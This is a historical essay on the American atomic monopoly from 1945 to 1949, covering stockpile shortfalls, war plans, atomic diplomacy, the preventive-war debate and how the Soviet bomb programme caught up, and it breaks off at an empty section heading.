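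The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were running very well, but only the type of bomb dropped on Hiroshima used their uranium-235. That type fires one piece of uranium into another like a shell from a gun, and it wastes most of its material. The implosion bomb, the type dropped on Nagasaki, uses explosives to squeeze a core until it passes the critical point. It is far more efficient, but its core was plutonium, and the plutonium supply was failing. The United States was also short of initiators, the small neutron sources that start the chain reaction at the right instant. The makeshift wartime workshops in Dayton, Ohio, had produced enough for a few bombs and could not supply many more.

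Getting a bomb to its target was just as difficult. A bomb weighed about 10,000 pounds, and a B-29, the standard heavy bomber, needed special fittings to carry one. The air force had 46 B-29s with these fittings at the end of the war, and only 23 still worked at the end of 1946. A B-29 could reach the main Soviet industrial centres only from bases in Europe or Asia. The first B-36, which could reach them from North America, arrived in 1948, but Strategic Air Command did not have its full B-36 fleet until 1951.

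Output recovered in 1948, partly because of better designs. That spring the Atomic Energy Commission tested three new bombs in the Sandstone series at Eniwetok atoll in the Pacific. Some had a "levitated" core, surrounded by a gap that lets the collapsing tamper pick up speed before it hits. Some had a "composite" core, which combined plutonium with uranium-235 and so put the Oak Ridge material into an efficient weapon. According to *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025), one design released nearly twice the energy of the first atomic device, and another released even more. The commission could now make more bombs, and more powerful ones, from the same stock of material.

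The Sandstone tests were not the only reason the arsenal grew. They ended in May 1948, too late to account for most of the 43 bombs built that year. Loeber lists four sites that joined the production network in 1947 to make explosives, metal cases and initiators and to assemble the finished weapons. These plants removed several bottlenecks. The Department of Energy's annual figures for total explosive power also imply that the average bomb went only from about 20 kilotons in 1947 to 25 in 1949 (a kiloton equals a thousand tons of TNT), while the number of bombs rose thirteenfold.

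Much of the weakness of 1946 and 1947 was avoidable. The army had put off new construction and was reluctant to pay for research whose benefits would plainly come after the war. After the civilian commission took over, the Senate spent weeks arguing over whether Lilienthal was too left-wing to run it. Truman had not known that the plants were decaying, and his administration did not intend it, though a government that hoped to trade its bombs away might have had some reason to let it happen.

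### Planning without the numbers

Officials kept the stockpile secret to leave Stalin guessing, but the secrecy also misled their own colleagues. Only weeks after Hiroshima, the army air forces made the first attempt to work out how many bombs the country needed. Major General Lauris Norstad sent the resulting study to Groves for comment in September 1945, and both documents appear in *Atomic Bomb Production* (Groves, 1945).

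Norstad's planners took the Soviet Union as the opponent and listed 66 cities of strategic importance, 15 of them a first priority. Ten of the 15 would take three bombs each to wreck, four would take two each and one would take a single bomb, for a total of 39. The planners added ten bombs for enemy air bases in the western hemisphere and ten for choke points such as the Dardanelles and the Suez Canal, which brought the total to 59. They expected to lose 35 percent of the bombers and thought about three quarters of the bombs dropped would fall close enough to their targets, so roughly 48 percent of the bombs sent would be effective. Dividing 59 by 0.48 gave a minimum requirement of 123 bombs. The same method applied to all 66 cities gave an ideal stock of 466.

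Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2012) estimates that the United States then had enough fissile material for one or two bombs. Groves did not mention this in his reply. He called the request excessive because the planners had underrated what each bomb could destroy. Assuming one successful bomb per city, the Nuclear Secrecy Blog calculates a minimum of about 73 bombs, which the stockpile did not reach until 1949. On Norstad's own assumptions, about six of the 13 bombs available in 1947 would have hit their targets, enough for two Soviet cities.

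According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012), the first joint war plan of 1946 called for dropping 196 atomic bombs on 20 Soviet cities. The planners had no reliable information about the stockpile, which held nine bombs. They assumed that plenty would be ready, and nobody corrected them. Later plans had the same problem, though less severely. Early in 1949 the joint planners revised a plan called Halfmoon, renamed it Trojan, and assigned 133 bombs to 70 cities, including eight to Moscow. The United States had 56 bombs that January, too few to carry out the plan.

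The Joint Intelligence Committee also had no information about the timing or scale of an American atomic attack when it estimated how far Soviet armies could advance in 1949. It therefore had to leave the country's main weapon, the atomic bomb, out of the calculation, and it noted that the bombs could be expected to make a difference.

Congress knew even less. In a January 1949 speech reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, Senator Brien McMahon said he did not know whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. McMahon had drafted the law that created the Atomic Energy Commission and had just become chairman of the congressional committee that oversaw the programme. The Ashburton Guardian's *Atomic Bombs* (1948) reported that Lilienthal had told members of another committee in secret testimony of "an adequate supply". In April 1947,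 Lilienthal had signed a document for Truman recording the military chiefs' view that the supply was not adequate.

The harm this secrecy did is hard to measure. The legislators who voted on the size of the army were the people most likely to overrate the bomb, and they did not know how many bombs existed. Cutting infantry divisions is easier if you believe the country has hundreds of atomic bombs. But the same secrecy may have kept Stalin from learning how little he had to fear, except where his spies had found out.

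### What the bomb won in negotiations

The United States first tried atomic diplomacy in London in September 1945, when the foreign ministers of the wartime allies met to draft peace treaties. Stimson had noted in his diary that Byrnes expected to benefit from having the bomb "in his pocket". Byrnes wanted the Soviet Union to loosen its hold on Romania and Bulgaria. He made no threat, but after Molotov brought up the bomb as a joke, Byrnes joked back that he might pull one out of his hip pocket if the Soviet side kept stalling. Stalin, who was directing Molotov by cable from Moscow, told him to stand firm, and the meeting broke up without an agreement. In December Byrnes accepted the Romanian and Bulgarian governments on the condition that they add a few outsiders.

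Historians disagree about how much Byrnes had counted on the bomb, but there is no sign that it helped him at the conference, and it may have hurt him. Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the American monopoly made the Soviet Union less willing to compromise, because Stalin thought that any concession would look like fear and invite more pressure. Molotov's behaviour in London fits this account well.

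The Iranian crisis of 1946 is the case in which an atomic threat is supposed to have worked. Britain and the Soviet Union had occupied Iran during the war and had promised to withdraw by 2 March 1946, but the Soviet troops stayed. The United States protested in diplomatic notes and backed Iran's complaint to the Security Council, and by early May the troops had gone. In 1952 Truman told reporters that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum. The White House corrected him the same day, and historians who searched the American records have not found one. Later versions of the story, in which Truman threatens to use the bomb, have no better support.

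Stalin also stood to gain an oil concession by withdrawing. The Iranian prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, had offered it subject to the approval of parliament, which could not properly vote on it while Soviet troops were in the country. Parliament rejected the concession in 1947, a year after the troops had left. Stalin may also have had the bomb in mind, but publicity at the United Nations and Qavam's bargaining are enough to explain the withdrawal without any atomic threat.

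Soon after the Soviet blockade of Berlin began in June 1948, Truman sent two groups of B-29s to Britain as a military gesture. Newspapers treated them as atomic bombers, and American officials were happy to let them. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* records that these B-29s were non-nuclear. The Air Force also had no atomic bombs to load, since every bomb belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission.

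The military tried to change that at the height of the crisis. On 21 July, Forrestal asked Truman to hand over the whole stockpile. In Wellerstein's account, which draws on Lilienthal's diary, Forrestal argued that divided control risked confusion in a surprise attack, and that the people who would use a weapon had to be familiar with it. Lilienthal answered that only the commission knew how to handle the bombs safely, and that civilian control was a question of principle for the president. Truman seems to have made up his mind already. "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon," he said, and then spoke of women and children. The secretary of the army, Kenneth Royall, complained that nearly all the money for atomic energy went on weapons, which made no sense if the country was not going to use them. Two days later Truman told his cabinet that he had refused the request.

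Stalin kept up the blockade for ten months after the bombers arrived and lifted it in May 1949, when it was clear that the airlift could feed the city indefinitely. The B-29s evidently did not make him give way. They may have helped to contain the crisis, since Soviet forces never seriously tried to shoot down the transport planes. Holloway thinks that the bomb probably made Stalin more careful about using force but also more stubborn in negotiation. But Stalin had other reasons not to start a war with the United States three years after the last one, and there is no evidence that separates their effect from that of the bombers.

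The American government also concluded that its atomic threat had to be credible. In September 1948 Truman tacitly approved NSC-30, the first official policy on atomic warfare. NSC-30 left the decision to use the bomb to the president and instructed the military to plan on the assumption that he might use it. It did not rule out using the bomb, on the grounds that any hint of reluctance might encourage a Soviet attack. That month Truman heard plans to build storage for atomic bombs in Britain, which would save ten days in an emergency. He told the officers present that he prayed he would never have to order an attack, but that he would if necessary.

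Nobody made an explicit threat in any of these episodes, so critics who wanted a harder line can correctly say that the United States never tried coercion, not that it tried and failed. But a serious ultimatum would have required the president to be ready to carry it out, and he had very few bombs, few aircraft that could carry them and a strong personal aversion to using them. A bluff might still have worked, but if it had failed, it would have revealed the weakness that the United States was keeping secret.

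According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, American nuclear diplomacy was aimed more at Britain than at the Soviet Union in the year and a half before the Berlin crisis. Wartime agreements gave Britain an equal share of the Congo's uranium and required each country to get the other's consent before using the bomb. In January 1948 Britain gave up the right of consent and let the United States take most of the ore for the next two years. This was the main atomic concession the Americans won in the period, and they got it without needing the bomb, because Britain needed Marshall Aid and technical information.

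### What an atomic offensive could have achieved

By late 1948 the secretary of defense wanted to know whether the attack on which all the war plans depended would win a war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the question to six officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. Their report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), came on 12 May 1949, the day the Berlin blockade ended.

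The committee evaluated the opening phase of Trojan, in which Strategic Air Command would attack 70 urban areas in about 30 days. It estimated as many as 2.7 million deaths and another 4 million casualties among the 28 million people in the target cities. Soviet industry would lose 30 to 40 percent of its capacity, though not permanently. Oil refining would suffer most, and fuel shortages would gradually slow the Soviet army, navy and air force.

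The committee expected that the Soviet government would not surrender and that the bombing would not critically weaken its hold on the population. It thought the attack would confirm official propaganda about foreigners for most Soviet citizens and make them more willing to fight. It also judged that Soviet forces could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, because they would start with adequate stocks and the bombing of refineries would hurt them only after they had arrived.

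All this assumed that every bomb reached its target. The Joint Chiefs had told the committee not to consider whether the bombers would get through, which they were studying separately. If Norstad's planners had been right in 1945 that about half the bombs would miss or go down with their aircraft, the damage would have been much less. The plan the committee was evaluating also needed more than twice as many bombs as the country had owned in January.

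Harmon and colleagues called the bomb the only means of inflicting rapid shock and serious damage on the Soviet war effort, and thought that the advantages of using it early in a war would be "transcending". The Joint Chiefs' draft reply was more optimistic. It pointed out that the attack would concentrate on vital industries, which would suffer more than the average, and it treated the psychological forecasts as informed opinion. The second point was fair, because nobody had evidence about how Soviet citizens would react to atomic bombing, though their reaction to the German invasion gave grounds for a guess. The argument continued over the next plan, Offtackle, which covered 123 cities. According to the National Security Archive, planners at Strategic Air Command expected it to "kill" or at least collapse Soviet industry, while critics in all three services doubted that it would.

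In 1949, an atomic attack could have severely damaged the Soviet Union, but it could not by itself have defeated the country or kept Soviet troops out of Paris. Earlier in the monopoly, such an attack could have done much less. These limits matter for every proposal to use the lead more aggressively.

### The argument for preventive war

The case for attacking first was simple, and intelligent people found it compelling. The Soviet Union was bound to build a bomb. After that, any war between the two powers would devastate both, and they were so hostile that war would probably come sooner or later. For the moment, the United States could fight without suffering atomic retaliation, and the West would survive. Each year of waiting made it more likely that war would come when the West might not survive it.

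Russell proposed in an October 1945 article that the United States form a confederation, invite the Soviet Union to join it and treat a refusal as grounds for war. He made versions of this argument until 1948, later denied having done so, and then admitted it in a 1959 BBC interview. He said he had expected the Soviet government to give way, but accepted that you cannot make such a threat unless you are prepared to have your bluff called. His aim was to put atomic weapons under a world authority, so his position was closer to Acheson's than it looks, although they differed over what to do if Stalin refused.

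In the Air Force the argument was mostly about surprise. *The Early War Plans* quotes General Curtis LeMay, who took over Strategic Air Command in October 1948, telling fellow commanders that the country did not have to take the first blow. He compared the situation to seeing a man start to swing a bat at your head. He said he was not proposing to attack Russia the next day, so he was arguing for pre-emption, a strike against an attack that has already begun or is about to. His predecessor, General George Kenney, went further. He feared that a surprise attack would cripple the American ability to respond, and he wanted the country to re-examine its objections to striking first. "It would not be a preventive war, because we are already at war," he wrote to the Air Force's chief of staff, using a definition of war that could justify an attack at any time.

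Military officers openly advocated preventive war mainly after the monopoly had ended. In September 1950 the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, Major General Orvil Anderson, after he told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet atomic plants in a week if ordered to. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Wasting Asset* (1989), finds that preventive war had much wider support in Washington in the early 1950s than people later remembered, and that officials constantly worried about when the balance would turn against them. The growth of the arsenal helps to explain the timing, because the United States could hardly have attacked anyone in 1947, and by the time it had several hundred bombs, the Soviet Union had the bomb too.

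By the Air Force's own estimates, the United States had both the monopoly and enough bombs for a knockout blow for only a few months, not the four years that advocates of preventive war tend to imagine. Norstad's planners had put the minimum at 123 bombs. American stocks passed that number in 1949, possibly after the Soviet test that year. If one successful bomb per city was sufficient, the United States had enough somewhat earlier in 1949. Both thresholds were approximate.

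Even with more bombs, the United States could have kept the Soviet Union from building its own only by destroying its atomic plants and preventing it from building new ones. American intelligence knew too little about the Soviet Union for the early planners to do more than generalise about targets, and a secret reactor is harder to find than a steelworks. The joint planners forecast that the Red Army would meanwhile overrun most of Western Europe. The Halfmoon planners expected Allied troops to fall back to the Rhine and then leave from French and Italian ports, with a later invasion to retake the continent. The Western allies would thus have first lost the countries they were trying to protect and eventually occupied Russia, which Wolfers had said in 1946 Americans would not do.

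The Truman administration never came close to choosing preventive war, and military weakness was only one reason. In the spring of 1948 Truman told the Atomic Energy Commission that he never wanted to have to use the bomb again. Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) asks why the United States did not at least try a threat. The size of the stockpile is part of the answer, but most American officials did not know it, so the lack of bombs cannot have held them back. Their main considerations must have been moral revulsion, the expectation that the monopoly would last for many years, and the difficulty of explaining to voters why their country had begun a war.

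President Dwight Eisenhower had no such shortage of bombs when he considered preventive war in 1953. His planners offered it as one of three options. According to *The Early War Plans*, he replied, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

Of the ways in which the United States is supposed to have squandered its lead, the failure to fight a preventive war is the least regrettable. Advocates of preventive war thought that war between the United States and the Soviet Union was likely once both had the bomb. That war has not happened, although the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came close enough to show that their fear was reasonable. But they were recommending the certain deaths of millions of people to avoid a war that was only probable, and their case required more confidence in that forecast than anyone could justify.

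### The bomb as a shield

Churchill claimed that the American bomb had shielded Western Europe, a protection that would have required neither threats nor war. The dates are consistent with his claim, since Marshall's offer of aid in June 1947 and the North Atlantic Treaty both came during the monopoly.

The size of the arsenal is harder to reconcile with the idea that the bomb shielded Europe. When Marshall spoke, the United States had about 13 bombs, and two months earlier it had none assembled. The Harmon committee later found that even a much larger attack would not seriously hinder a Soviet advance at the start. The bomb could not stop an invasion, but it could deter one by making Stalin expect to lose Moscow and Leningrad even if his army reached the Atlantic. That kind of deterrence can work with few bombs if the opponent thinks there may be many and that the president may use them.

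Deterrence also requires an opponent who is tempted to attack, and there is little evidence that the Soviet Union was. By figures that Nikita Khrushchev published in 1960, it cut its armed forces from over 11 million in 1945 to under 3 million in 1948. A country preparing to invade would be unlikely to do this, although American planners at the time still credited it with 113 tough divisions. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the war, and American industry had outproduced everyone else's. Both facts would have given Stalin pause even without the atomic bomb, and perhaps they were enough to keep him from attacking.

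The historian Kathryn Weathersby has published a record of Stalin's talks with the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung in April 1950 that is better evidence for the shield. The year before, Stalin had turned down Kim's request to invade South Korea. Now he agreed, and he cited the Soviet bomb as one reason the Americans were less likely to intervene. He also cited the communist victory in China, which probably mattered more, and he was speaking about Korea, not Europe. But he had evidently been taking the American monopoly into account, and its end made him somewhat bolder.

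The monopoly may also have protected Western Europe by reassuring it. Governments in Paris and Rome were more willing to defy their own communist parties, and businesses were more willing to invest, if they believed in the American guarantee. The Halfmoon war plan showed that this guarantee was weaker than it looked. Nobody can say how much this confidence contributed to the recovery, because a great deal of American money arrived at the same time.

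The shield probably existed, but it was smaller than Churchill claimed. It was the most defensible use the United States made of its lead, and it required little effort. But it is hard to give American policy much credit for it. The United States got this protection by owning bombs and keeping the number secret, and it would have had the same benefit if it had also maintained its reactors, trained its assembly crews and told its war planners what they had to work with.

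## Attempts to prolong the lead and the Soviet route to a bomb

The American government also tried to prolong its monopoly, because the bomb offered the most protection while no other country had one. It bought up foreign uranium, removed German scientists and material before the Soviets could take them, restricted exports and made most atomic information secret by law. These measures delayed the Soviet Union less than American officials hoped, largely because the Soviets obtained the plans of the Nagasaki bomb and several hundred tons of German uranium in the summer of 1945.

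### Buying up uranium

In June 1944 the United States and Britain created the Combined Development Trust, a joint agency for buying uranium and thorium ore around the world, with Groves as chairman. According to the Nuclear Museum, his geologists compiled information on more than fifty countries. The Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars through his personal bank account to hide the spending from Congress.

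By the end of 1945 the Trust seemed close to success. Groves (1945) reported that its nations controlled 97 percent of the output of the countries then producing uranium, in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, a letter of 3 December to the committee that oversaw Anglo-American atomic work. He assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. He called Soviet ore "far inferior" and doubted that the Soviet Union could use it unless it completely disregarded the cost of production.

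According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, the Trust hoped to exhaust the Congo deposits within ten years and was trying to get complete control of Portugal's uranium, which was enough for a country to do extensive experiments. The British had secured control over exports of monazite sand, a source of thorium, from the Indian state of Travancore. Groves told the committee that there was no evidence of high-grade deposits in the Soviet Union. The committee then reaffirmed that the Trust should seek exclusive control of all supplies, at least until there was a wider international arrangement.

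Groves weighed the cost of mining uranium as a company would, but Stalin disregarded it. Very little was known about Soviet uranium because few people had looked for it. Physics Today's *Soviet uranium boosters* describes how, before the bomb project, Soviet mineralogists needed more radioactive minerals for their research but had to do more research to find them. They also had to beg the state for money and prospect on top of their ordinary work. According to The New York Review of Books, once the government wanted uranium badly, prospectors found deposits in Central Asia, and prisoners mined them. The Trust also had no control over the ore in Soviet-occupied Saxony or in Czechoslovakia, which secretly agreed in November 1945 to supply the Soviet Union from its old mines at Jáchymov.

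The buying campaign still hurt the Soviet project. Oleynikov (2000) reports in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* that in May 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, had only seven tons of uranium oxide, less than a tenth of the minimum stock that Groves assumed. The Soviet Union could not make up the difference on the world market, and its own mines would take years to develop, but it was lucky enough to find a supply in Germany.

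### What the Americans took from Germany and what they left

The American army's Alsos mission searched Europe for German atomic scientists and materials. It captured Werner Heisenberg and most of the other leading members of the German uranium project. In April 1945, Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash seized a store of uranium at Stassfurt to keep it from the Soviets (HISTORY.com Editors, 2009). Groves believed this was most of the uranium available in Europe. A month earlier, at his request, American aircraft had bombed the Auer company's uranium refinery at Oranienburg, north of Berlin.

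Soviet teams found nearly 100 tons of fairly pure uranium oxide at Oranienburg that had survived the bombing, together with technical specifications. The physicists Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, whom the Soviet government had sent to Germany in the uniforms of secret police colonels, went looking for more. At a former paint factory in Berlin, they found records of a shipment of several hundred tons of uranium. Khariton and Kikoin traced the trading company's manager and handed him to military counterintelligence for interrogation. By the next morning he had named a town, Neustadt. The Soviet zone had ten towns with that name, and in the last of them the two physicists found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in barrels at a tannery.

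Kurchatov put the total taken from Germany at 300 tons of uranium oxide and other compounds. Germany's stocks included some uranium from the Belgian Congo, so the Trust had secured the Congo mine too late to keep all its ore from the Soviet Union.

The Americans did not get the most useful people either. Soviet physicists had little use for Heisenberg's formula for the critical size of a reactor, because they could already solve much harder cases numerically. They lacked people who knew how to make pure uranium metal by the ton. Nikolaus Riehl, Auer's chief scientist, knew how and had moved to a village west of Berlin in the hope that British or American troops would get there first. Soviet officers found him in mid-May and asked him to come to Berlin for a few days of talks, but he stayed with the Soviets for ten years.

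### Export controls

The United States had sold uranium to the Soviet Union during the war. When a Soviet purchasing agent asked for over 450 pounds of uranium compounds in January 1943, American officials at first refused because uranium was on a list of critical materials. Groves had the order approved because he feared that a refusal would reveal something about the American project, and he hoped to follow the shipment to the Soviets' laboratory. In *Hearings Regarding Shipment of Atomic Material* (1950), an investigator for a House committee testified that he knew of three such sales. The sales caused a political row, but they were far too small to matter. Oleynikov puts the Soviet purchases of spring 1943 at 10 kilograms of metal and 300 kilograms of compounds, while the first Soviet reactor would need about 50 tons of uranium.

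Controls on equipment would have mattered more, but they came late. Even after May 1945, Kurchatov's laboratory bought $250,000 worth of instruments from the United States. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required licences for trade in uranium and in equipment for making fissile material. General licensing of exports to the Soviet bloc followed in 1948, but the Western allies did not set up a joint committee to coordinate their controls until November 1949, after the Soviet test.

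The Soviet Union got much of what it lacked from Germany instead. It used German oscilloscopes, German nickel wire for enrichment filters, and a control board at the test site with 200 relays from a V-2 missile factory. It also needed metallic calcium to turn uranium compounds into metal, and at first had no plant that made it. From November 1945 to September 1946, aircraft carried calcium from a factory in Bitterfeld to the uranium works near Moscow, and imports continued until 1950. American troops had occupied Bitterfeld until July 1945, when they handed it over under the agreement on occupation zones. Removing the calcium equipment before they left would probably have delayed the Soviet program by some months, which is more than the formal export controls achieved. But few people outside the uranium industry would have thought of calcium as an atomic material.

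### Secrecy and the "atomic secret"

The American lead rested mostly on industrial plants and ore, although politicians and newspapers often spoke of a single "atomic secret". After Hiroshima, secrecy could still protect practical knowledge about which ways of making fissile material were worth paying for, along with thousands of details about pumps, alloys and explosives. The American government itself revealed much about the methods in the Smyth Report, published within a week of Hiroshima.

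Groves supported publication, and he and his advisers decided what the report could contain. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, he expected journalists to work out the broad picture anyway, including which methods had succeeded and roughly how, so he preferred an official account that withheld the details and marked the limit of what people could say. Some critics replied that the broad picture was more useful than the details, because anyone who followed it would discover them. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, called the report a serious breach of security in 1947.

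The Soviet government had a Russian translation in type by mid-November 1945 and published about 30,000 copies in January 1946. The translators worked mainly from the edition that Princeton University Press had published in September, but compared it with the army's first version. The army version mentioned an unforeseen "poisoning" effect in which some fission products absorb so many neutrons that they can stop a reactor. This effect had nearly prevented the reactors at Hanford from working. Someone removed the sentence about poisoning from the Princeton edition, but it appears word for word in the Russian one. The deletion probably drew attention to the problem it was supposed to hide.

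Riehl's group got a more practical benefit. They were purifying uranium by slow, repeated crystallisation until Riehl read in the Russian translation that the Americans had extracted it with ether. Two of his colleagues worked out the process, bought ceramic equipment for it in Germany and had it ready by June 1946.

Strauss's complaint has some merit, but the Smyth Report probably saved the Soviet Union only a little time. By the spring of 1943, Kurchatov had already read more than 200 intelligence reports on almost every aspect of the American project. But he could show stolen documents to only a few trusted colleagues, while any engineer could own the Smyth Report. It gave the Soviet programme a textbook it needed when it was about to take in tens of thousands of people.

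The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, then imposed much stricter secrecy. It created a category called "restricted data", which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material and using that material for power, unless the Atomic Energy Commission chose to release it. An idea could therefore be secret from the moment someone had it, even if no official had classified it. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

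The law came too late to delay the first Soviet bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had already given the Soviets a description of the plutonium bomb. Y-12's *United Nations Atomic Energy Commission stalls out* calls him the most important spy in history. He did not confess until January 1950.

### The cost to Britain

Britain started a serious bomb project before the United States did. As Zaidi and Dafoe recount, it later paused its own work and joined the Manhattan Project as a junior partner, sending its experts to work there. The British expected the partnership to continue after the war. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed on full collaboration after the defeat of Japan, and in December 1945 British and American officials were still drafting an agreement to replace the wartime one.

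The Atomic Energy Act ended this. It forbade the exchange of information about the industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country, including Britain, until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. McMahon, the bill's sponsor, later said he had not known about the secret wartime agreements. The British were also short of uranium ore. A wartime decision in the State Department's files acknowledged that sending the Trust's uranium to American weapons plants would leave Britain with no reserve for future use.

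In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb, and Britain tested one off the coast of Australia in October 1952. The Act had forced Britain to repeat expensive work that its scientists had already helped to do. It had also caused resentment in a country whose airfields American bombers needed.

The United States seems to have gained only by accident when it stopped sharing weapon designs with Britain. Fuchs returned to Britain in 1946 to work at Harwell, the atomic research centre, and he would have learned much more about later American weapons if the sharing had continued.

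### The Soviet programme from order to test

Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* describes a study by two RAND researchers, who found in Soviet journals at the Library of Congress that Soviet atomic work had begun at about the same time as American work. Many Americans had assumed that the Soviet Union started from nothing after Hiroshima. The Soviet wartime effort was still tiny. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, dates the decision to start it to February 1943 and counts 74 employees at Kurchatov's laboratory in April 1944, only 25 of them scientists. They produced their first kilogram of uranium metal that autumn.

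On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that made this laboratory the centre of a national programme. A Special Committee under Beria could give orders to any ministry, and a new agency, the First Chief Directorate, ran the mines, plants and institutes. No other department could interfere in the directorate's work or ask about it. Beria's secret police supplied prisoners for construction and mining. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, who sat on the committee, complained to Stalin in November that Beria was directing the programme without understanding the science.

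The programme then had to get through a series of industrial stages, each of which depended on the one before:

- **Uranium metal, from late 1945.** Riehl's group set up production in a former munitions plant at Elektrostal, near Moscow, with machinery taken from Auer. One vacuum furnace went to Siberia by mistake, and a cargo plane had to fetch it back.
- **An experimental reactor, 25 December 1946.** Kurchatov's F-1 reactor in Moscow needed about 50 tons of uranium and a large stack of very pure graphite. In November 1946, the uranium contained nearly a hundred times the permitted amount of boron, which absorbs neutrons. Investigators blamed a batch of graphite that the casting moulds were lined with. Riehl suspected that Soviet officers in Germany had swept up the uranium oxide from a shed that had once held boric acid.
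- **A plutonium reactor, 10 June 1948.** The production reactor at Combine 817 in the Urals took 150 tons of uranium. Early in 1949, corrosion and leaks forced the operators to shut it down for about two months. Workers removed the fuel partly by hand and received heavy doses of radiation.
- **Plutonium metal, spring 1949.** A chemical plant beside the reactor began to process its used fuel in December 1948. By June the programme had enough plutonium for one bomb.
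- **The test, 29 August 1949.** Khariton's weapons laboratory at Sarov, east of Moscow, had been working since 1946 on a copy of the Nagasaki bomb. The government had originally ordered it to have one ready by January 1948.

The test therefore came about twenty months behind schedule, although the project had the highest possible priority. Most of the delay was in producing plutonium. Kurchatov had shortened this stage where he could by building a reactor with graphite instead of heavy water, a rarer substance that also slows neutrons. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* reports that he told Stalin in 1946 that graphite would be quicker.

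The German uranium was just enough for the two reactors. Uranium oxide is about 85 percent uranium by weight, so 300 tons would yield roughly 250 tons of metal at best, and the reactors together needed about 200. Czech ore and low-grade Soviet ore were available from 1947, but Oleynikov concludes that German material made up most of the fuel even after the first loads.

The other route, enriched uranium, went badly. The first enrichment plant in the Urals started up in 1948 with 6,200 machines. Their bearings failed, and damp air turned the uranium gas into a powder that stuck to the inside of the machines. Engineers replaced nearly 5,000 leaky compressors and brought in German specialists, including Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate. The plant still could not enrich uranium beyond 75 percent, and the bomb designers wanted 90. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb containing uranium-235 until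 1951.

### What made the Soviet programme fast

Fuchs's contribution is the best known. He explained the implosion method and supplied a sketch of the bomb with its components and important dimensions, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) summary of Holloway's account. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, reported on implosion independently, which let the Soviets check one spy against another. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports the discovery that Oscar Seborer, an engineer at Los Alamos, had also passed on design information, which historians did not know for most of the Cold War.

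Credit for the Soviet bomb became a matter of national pride in Russia in the 1990s. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* describes a "bitter dispute" between those who credited the scientists and those who credited the intelligence services. The dispute reflected a worry that Russia could keep up with the West only by borrowing or stealing. Shamberg sides with the scientists and complains about publications that portray spies as the fathers of the bomb. Even a spokesman for Russian intelligence, quoted in The Moscow Times' *Ex-KGB*, conceded that the stolen data would have been useless if Soviet scientists had not been close to the answer themselves.

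Estimates of the time that outside help saved vary widely:

| Source of help | Time saved | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | "months or even years" | Holloway, as summarised by the Carnegie Corporation of New York |
| Espionage | about two years | "some estimates", according to the Federation of American Scientists |
| German uranium | one year | Kurchatov, as Khariton remembered it |
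| All German resources | up to five years | Oleynikov |

These figures should not be added together, because much of the work went on at the same time and the slowest part determined the date of the test. Khariton's laboratory could not have tested a bomb of any design before the plutonium was ready in June 1949. If Soviet designers could have finished their own bomb by then, the stolen drawings saved no time. They tested their own lighter, more powerful design in September 1951, but they had given priority to the American copy while working on it. The drawings therefore saved between zero and two years, and the usual estimate of one or two years is at the high end of that range.

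Spies also told Kurchatov early on which methods to pursue. This information had limited value because his laboratory had fewer than a hundred people and could do little with it, and most of it had been published by September 1945. Soviet intelligence also had blueprints of the enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, but the Soviet plant still broke down.

Oleynikov's estimate that German help saved the Soviet program five years is hard to reconcile with his own evidence. Czech and Soviet ore was reaching the processing plants in 1947, so without the German uranium the two reactors would have started later, but probably not five years later. Kurchatov's estimate that this uranium saved one year seems about right. German instruments, calcium and metallurgists may have saved some more time, since they helped make the uranium usable.

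There is no reliable estimate of the effect of knowing that a bomb was possible, but it was probably large. Stalin had received detailed intelligence for years, including stolen documents, and news of the first American test in July 1945, yet the Soviet project remained small. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki persuaded him to fund it on a national scale.

The British case gives a rough idea of how much priority mattered. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and legitimately knew much of what Fuchs had stolen, and Fuchs himself was helping them. Yet Britain took almost six years from its decision to its first test, while the Soviet Union took four. Britain had a smaller economy and spent less on the bomb. The Soviet government could also take any factory it wanted and send prisoners to work in the mines, very few of whom, Holloway remarks, ever went free. Priority did not prevent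 all waste in the Soviet project. Mikhail Pervukhin, the minister for the chemical industry and a member of Beria's own committee, was so angry at losing a heavy-water project that he barred it from his ministry's sites. The plant was built in the Arctic instead, opened in 1952 and never worked properly.

### Which barriers bought time

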